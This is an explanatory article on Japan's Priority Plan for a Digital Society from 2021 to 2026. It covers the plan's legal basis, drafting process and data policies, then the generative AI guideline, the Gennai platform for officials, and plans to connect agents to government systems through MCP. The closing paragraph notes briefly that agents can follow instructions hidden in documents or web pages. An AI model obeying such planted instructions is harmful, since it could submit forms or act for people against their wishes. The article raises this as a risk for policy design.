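# Japan's Priority Plan for a Digital Society and Its AI Provisions, 2021 to 2026

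## What the plan is, and its first editions in 2021 and 2022

The Priority Plan is the Japanese government's general programme for digital policy. The Digital Agency, which opened on 1 September 2021 to lead the reform of government computer systems and online services, drafts the plan with the other ministries. The cabinet adopts a new edition about once a year, and has so far done so on 24 December 2021, 7 June 2022, 9 June 2023, 21 June 2024, 13 June 2025 and 21 July 2026. Each edition lists what the ministries are to do about online procedures, government systems, data, cybersecurity and digital skills, and by when. The Japanese title, *Dejitaru shakai no jitsugen ni muketa jūten keikaku*, means roughly "priority plan for realising a digital society". Official English titles vary.

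The programme grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Digital Agency's *デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画* (2022), the June 2022 edition, says that during the pandemic national and local systems did not connect, responsibility for the My Number identity system was split among several ministries, and systems broke down repeatedly. It warns that more patchwork repairs would leave Japan behind other countries.

### One document, three legal roles

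The plan's main legal basis is the Basic Act on Forming a Digital Society, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in May 2021. The act sets out general principles, establishes the Digital Agency and requires a priority plan. The articles on the plan were numbered 37 and 38 in the Japanese text as first promulgated, *デジタル社会形成基本法* (2021). Amendments have since moved them to 39 and 40, as the contents list in Japanese Law Translation's *Basic Act on Forming a Digital Society* (2021) shows, so different editions cite different articles for the same duty. The act also lists fifteen items that the plan must cover, including communications networks, the circulation of information, and education. A table the agency published for the 2023 edition, *本計画とデジタル社会形成基本法第38条第２項各号に定める記載事項との対応関係* (2023), matches the chapters to these items.

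Two other laws also require plans, and the cabinet meets all three requirements with one document. The act on the use of information technology in public administration requires a development plan for government information systems. The Basic Act on the Advancement of Public and Private Sector Data Utilization requires a basic plan on data use, and under this law the government reports each edition to the Diet, which does not vote on it.

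The December 2021 plan is the first edition in law, but the cabinet had already adopted a plan with the same title on 18 June 2021, before the Digital Agency existed. The official overview of the June plan, the Digital Agency's *デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画* (2021), gives its legal basis as the old IT Basic Act of 2000 together with the data act. In the June plan, the government promised a "new priority plan" under the Basic Act soon after the agency opened. The new plan would also absorb a separate action plan for digital government and serve as the information systems plan. The December plan fulfilled that promise, and the agency's notice, *Priority plan for the Realization of digital society was approved*, presented it as the first since the agency's establishment. The June plan is still an important forerunner because much of the data policy comes from it.

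### How the cabinet arrives at an edition

The digital minister appoints an advisory council of outside experts, which discusses the direction of policy. The council reports before the cabinet makes its final decisions, according to *Can the New Digital Agency Transform Japan into a Tech-Savvy Society?*, an article on the news site Nippon.com.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party also submits proposals. Its digital policy headquarters handed one set to Prime Minister Suga Yoshihide on 25 May 2021, a little over three weeks before the June plan. A subcommittee had met twelve times since February. *デジタル社会推進本部 提言* (2022) lists its witnesses, who included Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, Fujitsu and NTT. The party's 2023 proposals, *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023), are dated 16 May, again about three weeks before the cabinet decision. The timing suggests that the party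 wanted to influence the text, but it is harder to tell how much of its advice the cabinet took.

From 15 April to 5 May 2022, the Digital Agency invited public comments on an inclusive digital society, startups and prosperity through digital technology. It received 800 comments and, according to its *「デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画」の改定に向けてご意見を募集します* (2022), used them to expand the passages on accessibility, regulatory reform, security, health care, education and skills. The cabinet adopted the 2022 edition about a month after the consultation closed.

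In the last step, the Digital Society Promotion Council, which the prime minister chairs and all ministers attend, took up the draft of the first edition on 24 December 2021, and the cabinet approved the plan the same day. The council meeting was scheduled for 9:40 to 9:55 a.m., according to the Digital Agency's *2nd Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society* (2021). Fifteen minutes is too short to negotiate a document of this size, so the ministries must have agreed on it beforehand.

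A committee under the same council, made up of the agency's chief officer and ministry officials, then reviews progress, so the ministries largely review their own work. The 2022 edition contains a promise to attach schedules and indicators to the measures "as far as possible" and to check them regularly. That wording allows some measures to have no schedule or indicator to check. The agency also promised to track broader figures, such as how satisfied people are with digital services and how many use them, and said in its *デジタルの活用で一人ひとりの幸せを実現するために* (2024) that it would publish them.

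### What an entry looks like, and what force it has

The 2026 edition of the Digital Agency's *Priority Plan for the Advancement of a Digital Society* has three parts: a general part on aims and priorities, a list of priority policies, and a plan for public reference databases. Each entry in the policy list gives a summary, a target with a deadline, and the ministries responsible.

One example is the policy of letting people carry their driving licence on the My Number Card, the national identity card with a chip. The June 2021 overview gave a deadline of the end of fiscal year 2024 (March 2025) for starting the service, and the Digital Agency's *「デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画」概要* (2024) kept it. The National Police Agency is in charge of licences. The government met the deadline, and the Digital Agency's *Priority Plan for the Advancement of a Digital Society* (2025) lists the driving licence among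 the card's functions as of the end of March 2025. The merger of the card with foreign residents' residence cards went less smoothly. The June 2021 overview gave a target of fiscal year 2025, but the 2024 overview promises only early implementation, without giving a year.

The verbs in some entries commit a ministry to build or start something. Others commit it only to study a question (*kentō suru*), which it can do for years without anything changing. In both 2022 and 2024, for example, the government said that it would advance its study of internet voting for Japanese citizens abroad.

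A cabinet decision binds the ministries as government policy, but it gives citizens no enforceable rights and puts no legal duties on companies. The government needs legislation from the Diet to change the legal position of anyone outside government. Under the 2022 edition, for example, the government would first work out whether reusing personal data across public and private services required amending the My Number law, and if so prepare the legislation in 2023. The residence card also required an amendment to the immigration law.

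The Digital Agency's influence over other ministries comes mainly through IT funding. According to the 2022 edition, the agency writes the government's basic policy on information systems, brings the ministries' system budgets together under its own budget, supervises their projects and builds the most important systems itself. It also supervises systems that local governments build with national subsidies. The June 2021 overview described the agency reviewing projects and deciding whether they could go on to the next stage. By 2024, there were reviews both when a ministry requested money and when it spent it.

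These powers apply only to work that involves a government system. If an entry concerns university teaching or private research, the agency may have no IT project to hold back, in which case it has to rely on persuasion and on the prime minister's council. The 2026 edition includes a heading on strengthening oversight of government systems, which suggests that the cabinet thought the existing controls were not enough.

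### The AI Act and the AI Basic Plan

Japan has had a separate law and plan for AI since 2025. The Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, or AI Act, is a framework law much like the Basic Act. The outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）の概要* (2025), starts from the Basic Act's principles and adds several for AI. Under these, Japan should keep the ability to develop the technology at home, support it from basic research through to use, ensure that development and use are transparent and proper, and take a leading part in international cooperation. The bill also provided for a national headquarters for AI strategy and an AI Basic Plan.

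The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026, one week before the 2026 edition of the Priority Plan. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) covers AI models, computing power, industry, defence, employment and the governance of AI risks across the whole country. The headquarters coordinates AI measures across government. The Priority Plan covers the systems, data and procedures that ministries and local governments run, which is where the Digital Agency has its project powers.

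Roughly, the AI Basic Plan sets the national direction, and the Priority Plan turns the part that concerns public administration into tasks for ministries. The two overlap, however: Gennai, the generative AI environment that the Digital Agency built for public servants, also features prominently in the AI Basic Plan, as proof that the government is "leading by example".

Japan already had separate documents on AI policy. A government council on innovation policy had adopted *ＡＩ戦略 2021* (2021) on 11 June 2021, a week before the cabinet approved the June plan. The draft of its successor, *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), listed education, research, data infrastructure and "digital government for the AI era" among the fields in which work had been going on since 2019. These separate documents probably explain in part why the first editions of the Priority Plan contain so little about AI.

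### AI in the editions of 2021 and 2022

The Basic Act's definition of a digital society includes AI-related technology, alongside the internet of things and cloud computing, among the technologies such a society uses. The plans that followed did not emphasize AI. The June 2021 overview mentions it as a means of raising productivity in ports, as a subject for university courses, and as part of the job of the officials who were to take charge of data strategy.

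The December 2021 edition set out six aims: growth, services such as health care and education, the regions, inclusion, skills, and international cooperation on data. None of them is about AI. The Digital Agency's official English summary, *Priority Policy Program for Realizing Digital Society* (2021), lists them as the sections of its second chapter. The opening paragraph of the Japanese text identifies data as the main gap, because Japan had built its networks but had not made adequate arrangements for producing, sharing and using it.

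The June 2022 edition repeats that diagnosis. Its strategy chapter has seven sections, and the last is on Web3.0, the idea of an internet built on blockchains, with proposals on digital tokens and on organisations that run by automatic contract. AI has no section. It appears in the chapter in four contexts:

- The drafters define data scientists as people who can use AI to draw new findings from large amounts of data, and count them among the 2.3 million digital workers whom the government wanted to train by fiscal year 2026.
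- They mention AI and connected devices as the technologies behind a future society that will depend on cyberspace and therefore need better security.
- They give the Digital Agency's head of data strategy responsibility for preparing data and for its use, "including AI".
- They name "AI computers", next to quantum computers and supercomputers, as computing infrastructure for Japan to develop.

Only the first of these includes a number and a date, and the number refers to digital skills in general. None of the four passages directs a ministry to use AI in its own work. The first government-wide provisions on generative AI appeared in the 2023 edition.

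Automation was already a serious commitment, though the plan seldom called it AI. One of the five "digital principles" in the 2022 edition is that machines should, as a rule, handle procedures for which the law had required paper, visual inspection or a person on site. The government had found about 5,000 such provisions and gave itself three years, to June 2025, to revise them. By the end of May 2025, on a wider count, it had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 provisions that needed it, or 98 per cent. Rules that required a person to inspect something by eye also ruled out image-recognition systems, so this work removed obstacles to AI before the plan contained much AI policy.

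### The data policies that came first

The cabinet adopted the data strategy in June 2021 as an annex to the forerunner plan. The strategy argues that public bodies hold more data than anyone else in Japan and should therefore become the country's largest platform. They would keep data where it is instead of pooling it, and connect it through common identifiers, shared standards and interfaces that private companies can also use. The agency was to check whether ministries followed the strategy's rules when it reviewed their IT budgets, which on paper gave it a way to enforce them.

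This design is built on base registries, which are official databases where offices handling many different procedures can look up basic facts about, for example, companies, land, buildings or qualifications. If every office can find a company's address in the same place, the company does not have to report it again each time. The government designated the first datasets in May 2021 and aimed to have the registries working by 2025.

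Addresses show why this was hard. The 2022 edition records that Japan had no master list of addresses and buildings that anyone could use for free, and no common identifier for them. Officials were also unsure whether a plot number might count as personal information. The agency produced a first version of the address data in fiscal year 2021. Three years later the work was still continuing, and a 2024 amendment required the government to draw up a dedicated improvement plan for the registries.

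Government Cloud is the corresponding project for infrastructure. Ministries and local governments used to run many of their systems on separate servers. Under Government Cloud, the Digital Agency selects several commercial cloud services and offers them as a common environment, with shared functions that each body would otherwise have to build itself. The "cloud-by-default" principle requires ministries to consider cloud services first when they plan new systems. Use began in fiscal year 2021 but grew quickly only later, from 671 systems in August 2024 to 2,918 in February 2025.

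Local governments were to move their core systems to standard versions on this cloud by fiscal year 2025. In January 2025 the agency expected 2,989 of the 34,592 systems (8.6 per cent) to miss the deadline. Those systems belonged to 554 of the 1,788 local bodies, or nearly a third.

The policy on cross-border data is called Data Free Flow with Trust. Japan proposed it in 2019, reasoning that countries will let data leave more freely if they can rely on its protection abroad. In the 2022 edition, the government aimed for concrete results at the G7 meetings Japan would host in 2023. The result was an international partnership under the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The partnership runs projects on the obstacles companies and governments face when sending data across borders.

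## The editions of 2023, 2024 and 2025: generative AI enters the plan

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the cabinet had adopted the 2022 edition. By the spring of 2023, ministries had to decide whether their staff could use such services at work, and with what information. A project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wanted them to go ahead. The LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), published in April, has a chapter on thorough use of AI in public administration, though it also lists the "plausible lies" of language models among the risks. In May, the AI Strategy Council, a government panel of experts, compared generative AI with the internal combustion engine in its *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）*. The council argued that the technology suited Japan, partly because the country's workforce was shrinking so fast.

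According to The Japan News' *Japan to promote use of generative AI while addressing risks* (2023), the government's draft innovation strategy would encourage the use of generative AI and build up domestic development while dealing with copyright infringement and leaks of confidential information. The ministries also made an agreement on their own staff's use of ChatGPT and similar services for official work. The agreement had reached version 2.1 by the time the generative AI guideline replaced it.

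Japan also chaired the G7 that year and launched the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on international rules for advanced AI. The current version of the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026) lists three results: guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and guiding principles for everyone involved with AI.

### The 2023 edition: a heading and a few tasks

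AI was not the main subject of the edition of 9 June 2023. Three days earlier, the digital minister, Kono Taro, presented the draft to the prime minister's council in a ten-minute meeting. He began with new functions for the My Number Card, as the minutes show. But AI now had a heading of its own, "response to the rapid progress and spread of AI". Under it, the roadmap for the 2023 edition gave out these tasks:

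- The Cabinet Office was to coordinate the ministries' AI work and promote the use of AI in society.
- The Cabinet Office and the ministries for communications, education and the economy were to build up Japan's basic capacity to develop AI.
- The Digital Agency was to prepare data held by public bodies.
- The Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and the Cabinet Secretariat were to carry out "necessary study and efforts" on using AI in administration.
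- The education ministry was to write a guideline on AI in schools.

Only the last of these names a definite product. The three bodies could have satisfied the wording on AI in the ministries' own work by doing little more than holding meetings.

The data task was more concrete. Under the roadmap's data strategy section, the Digital Agency had to decide which administrative data to prepare as a foundation for AI, clean those data by correcting errors and inconsistent formats so that software could read them, and look for cheaper ways to do such work. The task followed naturally from the 2021 data strategy, with AI as a new reason for doing it.

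The targets were weak. The 2023 edition's collection of measures opens with a reminder that the law requires, in principle, a concrete goal and a deadline for each measure. Two of its 154 entries come under the AI heading. The first has a dash in place of a target. Under it, the communications ministry was to contribute to international rules on AI through the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that Japan chaired at the time.

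The second entry contains the only numerical target under the AI heading. The economy ministry was to publicise its guidance on AI contracts and AI governance through ten talks or similar events by the end of fiscal year 2023. That guidance dated from 2018 to August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Seven more entries have AI in their titles, on subjects such as firefighting, ports, chips and university courses. None of the nine titles refers to generative AI.

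### The 2024 edition: a national weakness, but still the last heading

The official overview of the 2024 edition lists the slow adoption of generative AI, along with poor use of data, as a reason for the declining competitiveness of Japanese industry. The proposed response included "thorough use of AI and data".

The priority measures, however, placed AI under the last of eight headings, on advanced technologies, together with Web3.0, quantum technology, digital twins (virtual copies of physical things) and the next generation of mobile networks. The AI paragraph had three aims: to speed up innovation in AI and through AI, to make AI safe, and to cooperate internationally. Japan would continue to lead through the Hiroshima AI Process. The paragraph contained no deadline, number or specific task for any ministry. Elsewhere in the overview, the government promised to keep expanding university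 teaching in mathematics, data science and AI, and to support research on AI for disaster prevention.

Two other provisions mattered more for what followed. The cabinet decided that the government needed rules as guardrails for the use of AI, arguing that such rules would also help innovation. The guideline cites this passage as part of its background. The cabinet also wanted to enlarge the Digital Agency to about 1,500 people for the time being. The agency's introduction to the 2024 edition lists three areas of work that the extra staff would strengthen: AI and data, shared systems for national and local government, and the joint reform of rules, working practices and systems.

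From December 2023 to March 2024, the Digital Agency had staff from central ministries and some municipalities try out text-based generative AI, according to its *2023年度 デジタル庁・行政における生成AIの適切な利活用に向けた技術検証を実施しました*. Despite these trials, the 2024 edition of the plan, which the cabinet adopted on 21 June, still described AI mainly as a field of research and diplomacy.

### The 2025 edition: AI comes first

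In the edition of 13 June 2025, the first group of priority measures is about using AI and other digital technologies throughout society, and the first item in that group is about AI itself. The Digital Agency justifies this change largely by a projected fall in the working-age population, from 73.7 million in 2024 to 55.4 million in 2050. It argues that both government and business need AI to keep services going with fewer people. It also repeats the complaint about slow adoption of generative AI, and adds that Japan ranked 31st of 67 countries in a 2024 digital competitiveness index and had a digital services trade deficit of 6.65 trillion yen that year.

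The edition contains four main commitments on AI in government.

The Digital Agency would build a shared AI platform in-house for the government and other public bodies, provisionally named Government AI. The working version is called Gennai. The government would also organise and release data it holds that AI systems could use. The passage gives no opening date, budget or target for the number of users.

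Each ministry would appoint a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) to promote generative AI and manage its risks. Under the guideline, the ministry's head of digital affairs or a deputy at that level can take on the role, so ministries need not create a new post.

**An advisory board.** The Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board, set up under the prime minister's digital council, would advise ministries on their projects.

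Under the plan, the Digital Agency would first set up a team, then arrange for local governments and companies to improve and develop AI services together in the short term, and finally spread those services across the country. Because a small town could hardly prepare its own training data and quality rules, the agency would supply basic data, offer safe environments in which interested local governments could develop their own AI tools, and share prompts and applications that work well for administrative tasks.

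These commitments are firmer than the 2023 promise of a study, because they name things the Digital Agency and the ministries must create. But they have no dates, so it is hard to tell when any of them is late.

The second group of measures, titled "AI-friendly environment", has seven items in the one-page outline of the 2025 edition, including base registries, open data, compatible data formats and the revision of rules that obstruct AI. It also includes work on a new legal framework for data use. Most of this, including the base registries, was older work under a new name. The 2023 edition already had an entry on spreading data centres across the country. In 2025 their stated purpose was to provide computing power for AI, at sites chosen with electricity supply in mind.

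For private companies, the government would apply and publicise the AI Business Operator Guidelines of 2024. The plan's English translation uses the word "enforcement", which is misleading because the guidelines support voluntary efforts by businesses. The edition includes the Hiroshima AI Process and the United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024 as part of the international background.

The plan also noted that AI agents had become widespread and that AI was beginning to operate other systems on people's behalf. The rules for ministries did not reflect these changes until later.

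### How the generative AI guideline works

A board of senior officials under the digital council adopted the guideline on 27 May 2025, 17 days before the cabinet decision. The CAIOs and the advisory board come from this document, so the 2025 edition gave cabinet backing to arrangements that officials had already made. The guideline is one of the government IT standards that ministries must follow. This description follows the revised version of 12 June 2026.

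The guideline applies to government systems that take text or speech as input and produce text, images or speech. It does not apply to systems that handle state secrets or sensitive information on national security and public order. The Digital Agency expects independent administrative agencies to act in line with it and hopes that local governments will consult it where useful.

**How a ministry decides that a project is high-risk.** Officials fill in a questionnaire that suggests a risk level on the basis of three matters:

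- *The task.* Risk is high where an error could seriously affect people's rights, safety or property, or a company's business. The same goes for sensitive policy areas and for work that requires a professional qualification or a full explanation of decisions.
- *The users.* A service open to the general public carries more risk than one for officials. Outside users who can judge the output themselves, such as local governments, do not necessarily raise the risk.
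- *The human check.* Risk rises if nobody judges whether the output is appropriate before it takes effect.

The guideline gives three examples. The task alone points to high risk if an error by the AI could change the result of an official procedure and force a company to stop operating. A search tool that summarises public services for registered users and directs them to the right page counts as low risk. A tool that writes e-mail replies and sends them without an official reading them first is high-risk, even if only one ministry uses it for minor business.

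The last case depends heavily on the human check. A ministry could lower the rating of many tools by having an official approve each output, but an official with hundreds of outputs to approve may not read them closely. The guideline partly addresses this by requiring officials to consider how people will actually use the system, for example whether they can easily consult the sources behind an answer, and by forbidding them to apply the three criteria mechanically.

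**Who reviews it.** The procedure has four steps:

1. The officials planning the project and their CAIO assess the risk.
2. If high risk seems likely, the CAIO reports the project to the advisory board, with its purpose, the measures to reduce risk and the plans for keeping up quality.
3. The board, made up of outside experts and possibly officials, assesses the project and gives advice.
4. The CAIO makes the final decision on the risk level.

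The CAIO must also report any project that later becomes risky, and sends the board an overview of the ministry's AI systems about once a quarter. The board can request a report on any project. Ministries can take smaller questions to an AI help desk at the Digital Agency.

The policy is to introduce low-risk uses quickly and to support riskier ones once the ministry has taken suitable precautions, so a high-risk rating does not stop a project. The board's listed functions are to assess and advise, not to veto. The CAIO, who decides on the rating, is also responsible for promoting AI in the ministry. The Digital Agency has more leverage because it checks planned AI systems and their risk measures as part of its supervision of government IT projects.

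The agency runs the board's secretariat while building the platform that the ministries are to share, so it is not an independent reviewer of that platform. Japan's AI Safety Institute takes part in the board's work and brings expertise from outside the agency. For systems that the agency supplies to other ministries, the guideline requires a clear division of responsibility between the agency and those ministries.

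### What suppliers have to accept

Because the guideline does not bind companies directly, officials must obtain what they need from them through tender conditions, contracts and supervision. Officials have one check sheet for procurement and another for contracts.

A cloud service that handles confidential information must, in principle, be on the government's list of services that have passed its security assessment, ISMAP. A company that offers several AI models through its cloud platform can register the platform instead of each model, which makes it easier for ministries to use new models, including foreign ones. Registration does not replace the guideline's checks on risks specific to generative AI.

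Ministries may not, in principle, enter confidential information into public services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms. Even for other information, they must define the permitted tasks in advance and approve each application. The same applies to free services. Since a February 2025 government notice about the Chinese service DeepSeek and similar tools, ministries must seek advice from the National Cybersecurity Office before using them, because a foreign government could inspect or seize data on servers in its territory.

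The guideline also lists commercial risks, including dependence on one supplier and the higher costs and fixed biases that could come from relying on one family of models. It also lists the risk that officials might publish statements against the national interest because a model does not adequately reflect Japanese language, culture or history. This risk is a reason for ministries to want domestic models, although the guideline does not require them to buy any.

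### Criticism and the revision of June 2026

In January 2026, the advisory board's secretariat listed points to fix in the guideline's first version. The list, in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定方針案* (2026), included the types of AI covered, the logic of the risk test and both check sheets. The secretariat argued more generally that the technology and its uses were developing so quickly that unforeseen risks could appear.

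It brought detailed amendments to the board in March. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan* (2026), the public could comment from 18 March to 8 April, the senior officials' board approved the revision in writing on 12 June, and the revision took effect on 1 September.

The government's answer to the criticism of the risk test was to revise the criteria and to state that the CAIO decides after consulting the help desk or the board. The other main changes were:

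- The guideline covers more types of AI, and its examples of risk include images that resemble existing works and synthetic voices that resemble those of well-known people.
- Ministries must consider audits of their AI systems, keep logs suited to generative AI and control who can access confidential information.
- If the public will use a system, the ministry must prepare terms of use and obtain each user's consent.
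- Officials must consider the effects of major model updates and take reasonable steps to correct infringements of rights once they know of them.
- The check sheets contain new points on keeping control of a system.

CADE's *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use* (2026), a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the result as stronger oversight. That is fair for audits, logs and incident reporting, but less so for AI agents. Systems that include agents, or that take in images or produce video, now come under the CAIOs, the board and the incident rules, but the guideline sets no detailed general requirements for them. The one specific provision is that where officials can build their own agents, they must report any agent whose output nobody checks.

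Some of the supporting material is not public. The Digital Agency's March 2026 draft, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案*, restricts two new reference papers to use within government, one on intellectual property and one on terms of use for public-facing systems. People outside government have a direct interest in knowing what officials must look for on both subjects.

### New and continuing provisions

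| Edition | New provisions on AI | Carried over from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A separate AI heading; study of AI in administration; a guideline for schools; cleaning of administrative data for AI | Work on international AI principles; guidance on AI contracts; AI in ports and university courses |
| 2024 | Slow adoption of generative AI as a national problem; a call for guardrail rules; AI and data as a reason to enlarge the Digital Agency | International rule-making, through the Hiroshima AI Process; AI teaching at universities |
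| 2025 | AI as the first priority; Government AI; a CAIO in each ministry; the advisory board; joint AI services with local governments and companies | The concern about slow adoption; the Hiroshima AI Process; base registries, open data and the spread of data centres, now under the "AI-friendly" heading |

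## The 2026 edition: AI in the work of government

The 2025 edition put AI first, and the edition of 21 July 2026 includes it in every group of measures. In the Digital Agency's English outline, each of the eight groups of priorities has AI or AI transformation in its title or in the title of one of its items. "Use of AI in an Integrated Manner" is also now a principle of the plan, listed right after the basic principles for forming a digital society.

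The new term is AI transformation, or AX, which the government usually writes together with digital transformation as "AX/DX". The Digital Agency's 3 June 2026 briefing for ministries, *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について*, defines AX as using AI to change products, services, business models, and an organisation's work and culture to gain a competitive advantage. That definition fits a company better than a ministry. The second AI Basic Plan defines AX in a way that suits government better, as rebuilding work and organisations on the assumption that AI is available.

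In the briefing, the agency warns that if an office adds AI to a process full of duplicated steps, exceptions and scattered data, it will only carry out an inefficient process faster. The office should simplify the process and put its data in order before applying AI. This takes people who understand both the rules and the systems, and ministries are short of them. For fiscal year 2025 the government authorised 33 extra posts in the ministries' IT management offices. When the agency surveyed those offices in June 2025, they had filled or expected to fill only 22.

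### Gennai, from one agency to 180,000 officials

Gennai is a website where officials can chat with language models and open ready-made AI applications. All of the Digital Agency's staff, more than 1,100 people, could use it from 7 May 2025. According to figures the agency presented in February 2026, 717 people used the chat function between May and July 2025, 378 used the tool for writing documents and 324 used the one for summaries. The agency counted anyone who had run a tool even once, so the figures do not measure how much anyone's work changed. The ten most popular applications were all general ones, and none of the tools written specially for government, such as those for researching legislation or searching past answers in the Diet, was among them.

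The agency also used AI on jobs for other ministries. The agriculture ministry had more than 20 hypotheses to test on 8,095 replies to a survey of rice farmers. The agency estimated that AI cut the work from about two months for one official to about three days. A prototype for the police, who look for social media posts recruiting people for crimes, cut the number of posts officers had to read to about a third. Both jobs suit AI because they involve large amounts of text and a person can check a sample of the results, but they are not typical of a ministry's daily work.

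On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae gave seven instructions at the government's AI strategy headquarters. The first was to make thorough use of Gennai and let more than 100,000 officials use it from May 2026. The Digital Agency had 4.4 billion yen for Government AI from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget. Nineteen ministries and agencies began trial use in January. In February the agency planned for about 130,000 accounts. By May it planned for about 180,000, covering all headquarters staff and some regional office staff.

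A Digital Agency status report shows that about 100,000 officials had access on 29 May 2026, so the government more or less met the prime minister's deadline. The other 80,000, including staff of the defence, education, health and economy ministries, were to follow from June. These figures cover people who can log in, but the extract from the second AI Basic Plan published by the Cabinet Secretariat describes AI use by all 180,000 as already under way.

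By August 2026, according to a later Digital Agency briefing, Gennai had more than 40 applications. Officials could choose between four chat models, one from Amazon and three from Anthropic. If their ministry's rules allowed it, they could enter information up to the middle of the government's three confidentiality grades. The agency was also collecting an estimated 18 million pages of documents to make Gennai's answers more accurate.

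The most ambitious application is a tool that NTT Docomo Business is developing to draft answers to questions in the Diet. Officials have little time between receiving a question and the debate, and the answer has to agree with earlier answers, the law and government policy. The tool analyses the question, looks for evidence, drafts an answer, predicts follow-up questions and checks for contradictions. The agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries as evaluators, and 39 younger officials tried a prototype in July. The agency planned a trial release for about October.

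On 24 April 2026, the agency also released part of Gennai's code as open-source software, mainly so that local governments could set up similar services. It does not promise to maintain the code permanently.

### Still a trial

Despite these numbers, the plan treats Gennai as a trial. Entry 1-5 in the 2026 edition's list of priority policies requires the Digital Agency to examine during fiscal year 2026 whether the benefits justify the cost, how Gennai compares with other commercial language models, and how much domestic models contribute to Japan's autonomy in AI. The agency will then "consider" starting full use from fiscal year 2027.

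The agency's own timetable sounds more certain, listing full use as the next stage, which ministries must pay for from their own budgets. Ministries normally submit budget requests at the end of August, seven months before the trial ends, so they have to decide how many users to fund before they see the full results. According to the June briefing, each ministry will be able to use Gennai only for as many staff as it can fund. Full use could therefore reach fewer people than the trial, although in February the agency hoped for up to 280,000 daily users.

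### The 20 per cent target

Entry 1-5 also contains the most specific promise about AI in government. By 2030, ministries should spend 20 per cent less staff time on tasks where they have introduced AI, and the quality of their work and services should improve.

To measure a 20 per cent cut, the agency needs to know how long the tasks took before, but the entry gives no base year, survey or sample of tasks. Earlier task times become harder to reconstruct as time passes, and at least 100,000 officials already had access to Gennai when the cabinet set the target. Another target in the same list does have a baseline. For a service that helps local governments pay benefits, the target is to cut staff time on online applications by 80 per cent compared with before the service was introduced.

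It is also unclear which tasks count. "Tasks where AI is introduced" could mean everything that officials do with a Gennai account, or only the processes that a ministry has rebuilt around AI. Suppose an official works 40 hours a week and uses AI for tasks that used to take four hours. A 20 per cent cut saves 48 minutes, or 2 per cent of the week. If those tasks used to take 20 hours, the same cut saves four hours. Both results would meet the target. A ministry could also meet it by introducing AI only where savings are easy. That might be sensible, but the percentage would then be a poor measure of the effect on government as a whole.

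The average saving also depends on how the agency weights tasks. The estimated saving in the rice survey was over 90 per cent, but a ministry rarely runs such a survey. If the agency gave every task equal weight, a few large savings like this could hide small ones in daily work. For an accurate average, it would have to weight tasks by the hours they take and include the time officials spend checking and correcting what the AI produces. The entry has no indicator for quality.

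In February, the agency planned to use fiscal year 2026 to test and establish ways of measuring the effects of AI. The cabinet chose the 20 per cent figure before that work was due to finish, and the entry does not mention these plans. KDDI, the telecommunications company that supports Gennai's users during the trial, is collecting their opinions to help the agency decide whether to use Gennai permanently. Opinions can show which tools people like, but officials may misjudge how much time the tools save.

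The staged rollout offered a better test because, in April 2026, some ministries had Gennai and others were still waiting. The agency could have timed the same routine task in both groups. It could still do this with new applications by giving them to some offices first.

### Agents built by officials, and the rules for them

Under entry 1-5, the agency must also add to Gennai, in fiscal year 2026, an environment where officials without technical knowledge can create AI applications, have agents run them automatically, and share them. The planned date is about October, according to the August briefing. An official describes a procedure in ordinary language, such as how to check a permit application against the criteria. The AI turns the description into a "skill", a structured document with the steps, criteria, reference data, exceptions and format of the result. An agent can then carry out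 the skill, linking dozens or hundreds of steps if necessary. Officials in other ministries can reuse and improve the skill through a marketplace.

The agency argues that much of the government's know-how exists only in the heads of individual officials, and that a written skill is easier to hand over to a successor. But a wrong criterion in a widely shared skill could affect many offices, and the people who download it may know less about the task than its author.

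In its principles for Gennai, which it planned to publish as a government standard around October, the agency warns that dependence on AI can weaken critical thinking. It also tells officials not to leave to AI any skill that they do not understand and possess themselves. That instruction is hard to reconcile with a marketplace meant to let people run procedures that someone else has worked out.

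Entry 1-5 requires rules for managing these agents inside Gennai, also in fiscal year 2026. The general rules may take longer. Under entry 1-6, the agency is to collect examples of agents in the ministries and decide by March 2027 whether to revise the generative AI guideline, which has few requirements specific to agents. The entry calls for a revision only "as necessary". There is a case for collecting examples first, since rules written before anyone has used a tool tend to miss the real problems. Until then, a lot depends on the rules for Gennai.

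### Giving agents access to government systems

Entry 1-14 is about letting agents look things up and take actions in other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or similar standards. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The owner of a system sets up a program, the MCP server, which lists the system's functions, such as "find this certificate" or "submit a change of address", in a standard format. An AI application reads the list, chooses a function, sends the necessary details and receives the result.

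Without a common standard, developers may have to write a separate connection between each AI application and each system, so ten applications and fifty systems could need 500 connections. With MCP, each application and each system needs to support the standard only once, for a total of 60 implementations.

By March 2027, the Digital Agency is to identify uses for agents and decide how government systems should support MCP. Implementation would begin in fiscal year 2027. The agency is to act early on systems where links to outside services would help the public, such as Mynaportal, the government's online portal for individuals. A person could then, in principle, ask an AI assistant to handle a procedure instead of filling in a form.

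The entry makes security a condition of access, but MCP does not settle the hardest questions. The agency will have to decide which functions to open, how a system checks whom an agent represents, and which steps need that person's confirmation. Agents can also follow instructions hidden in a document or web page, which is much more dangerous if the agent can submit forms than if it can only answer questions.

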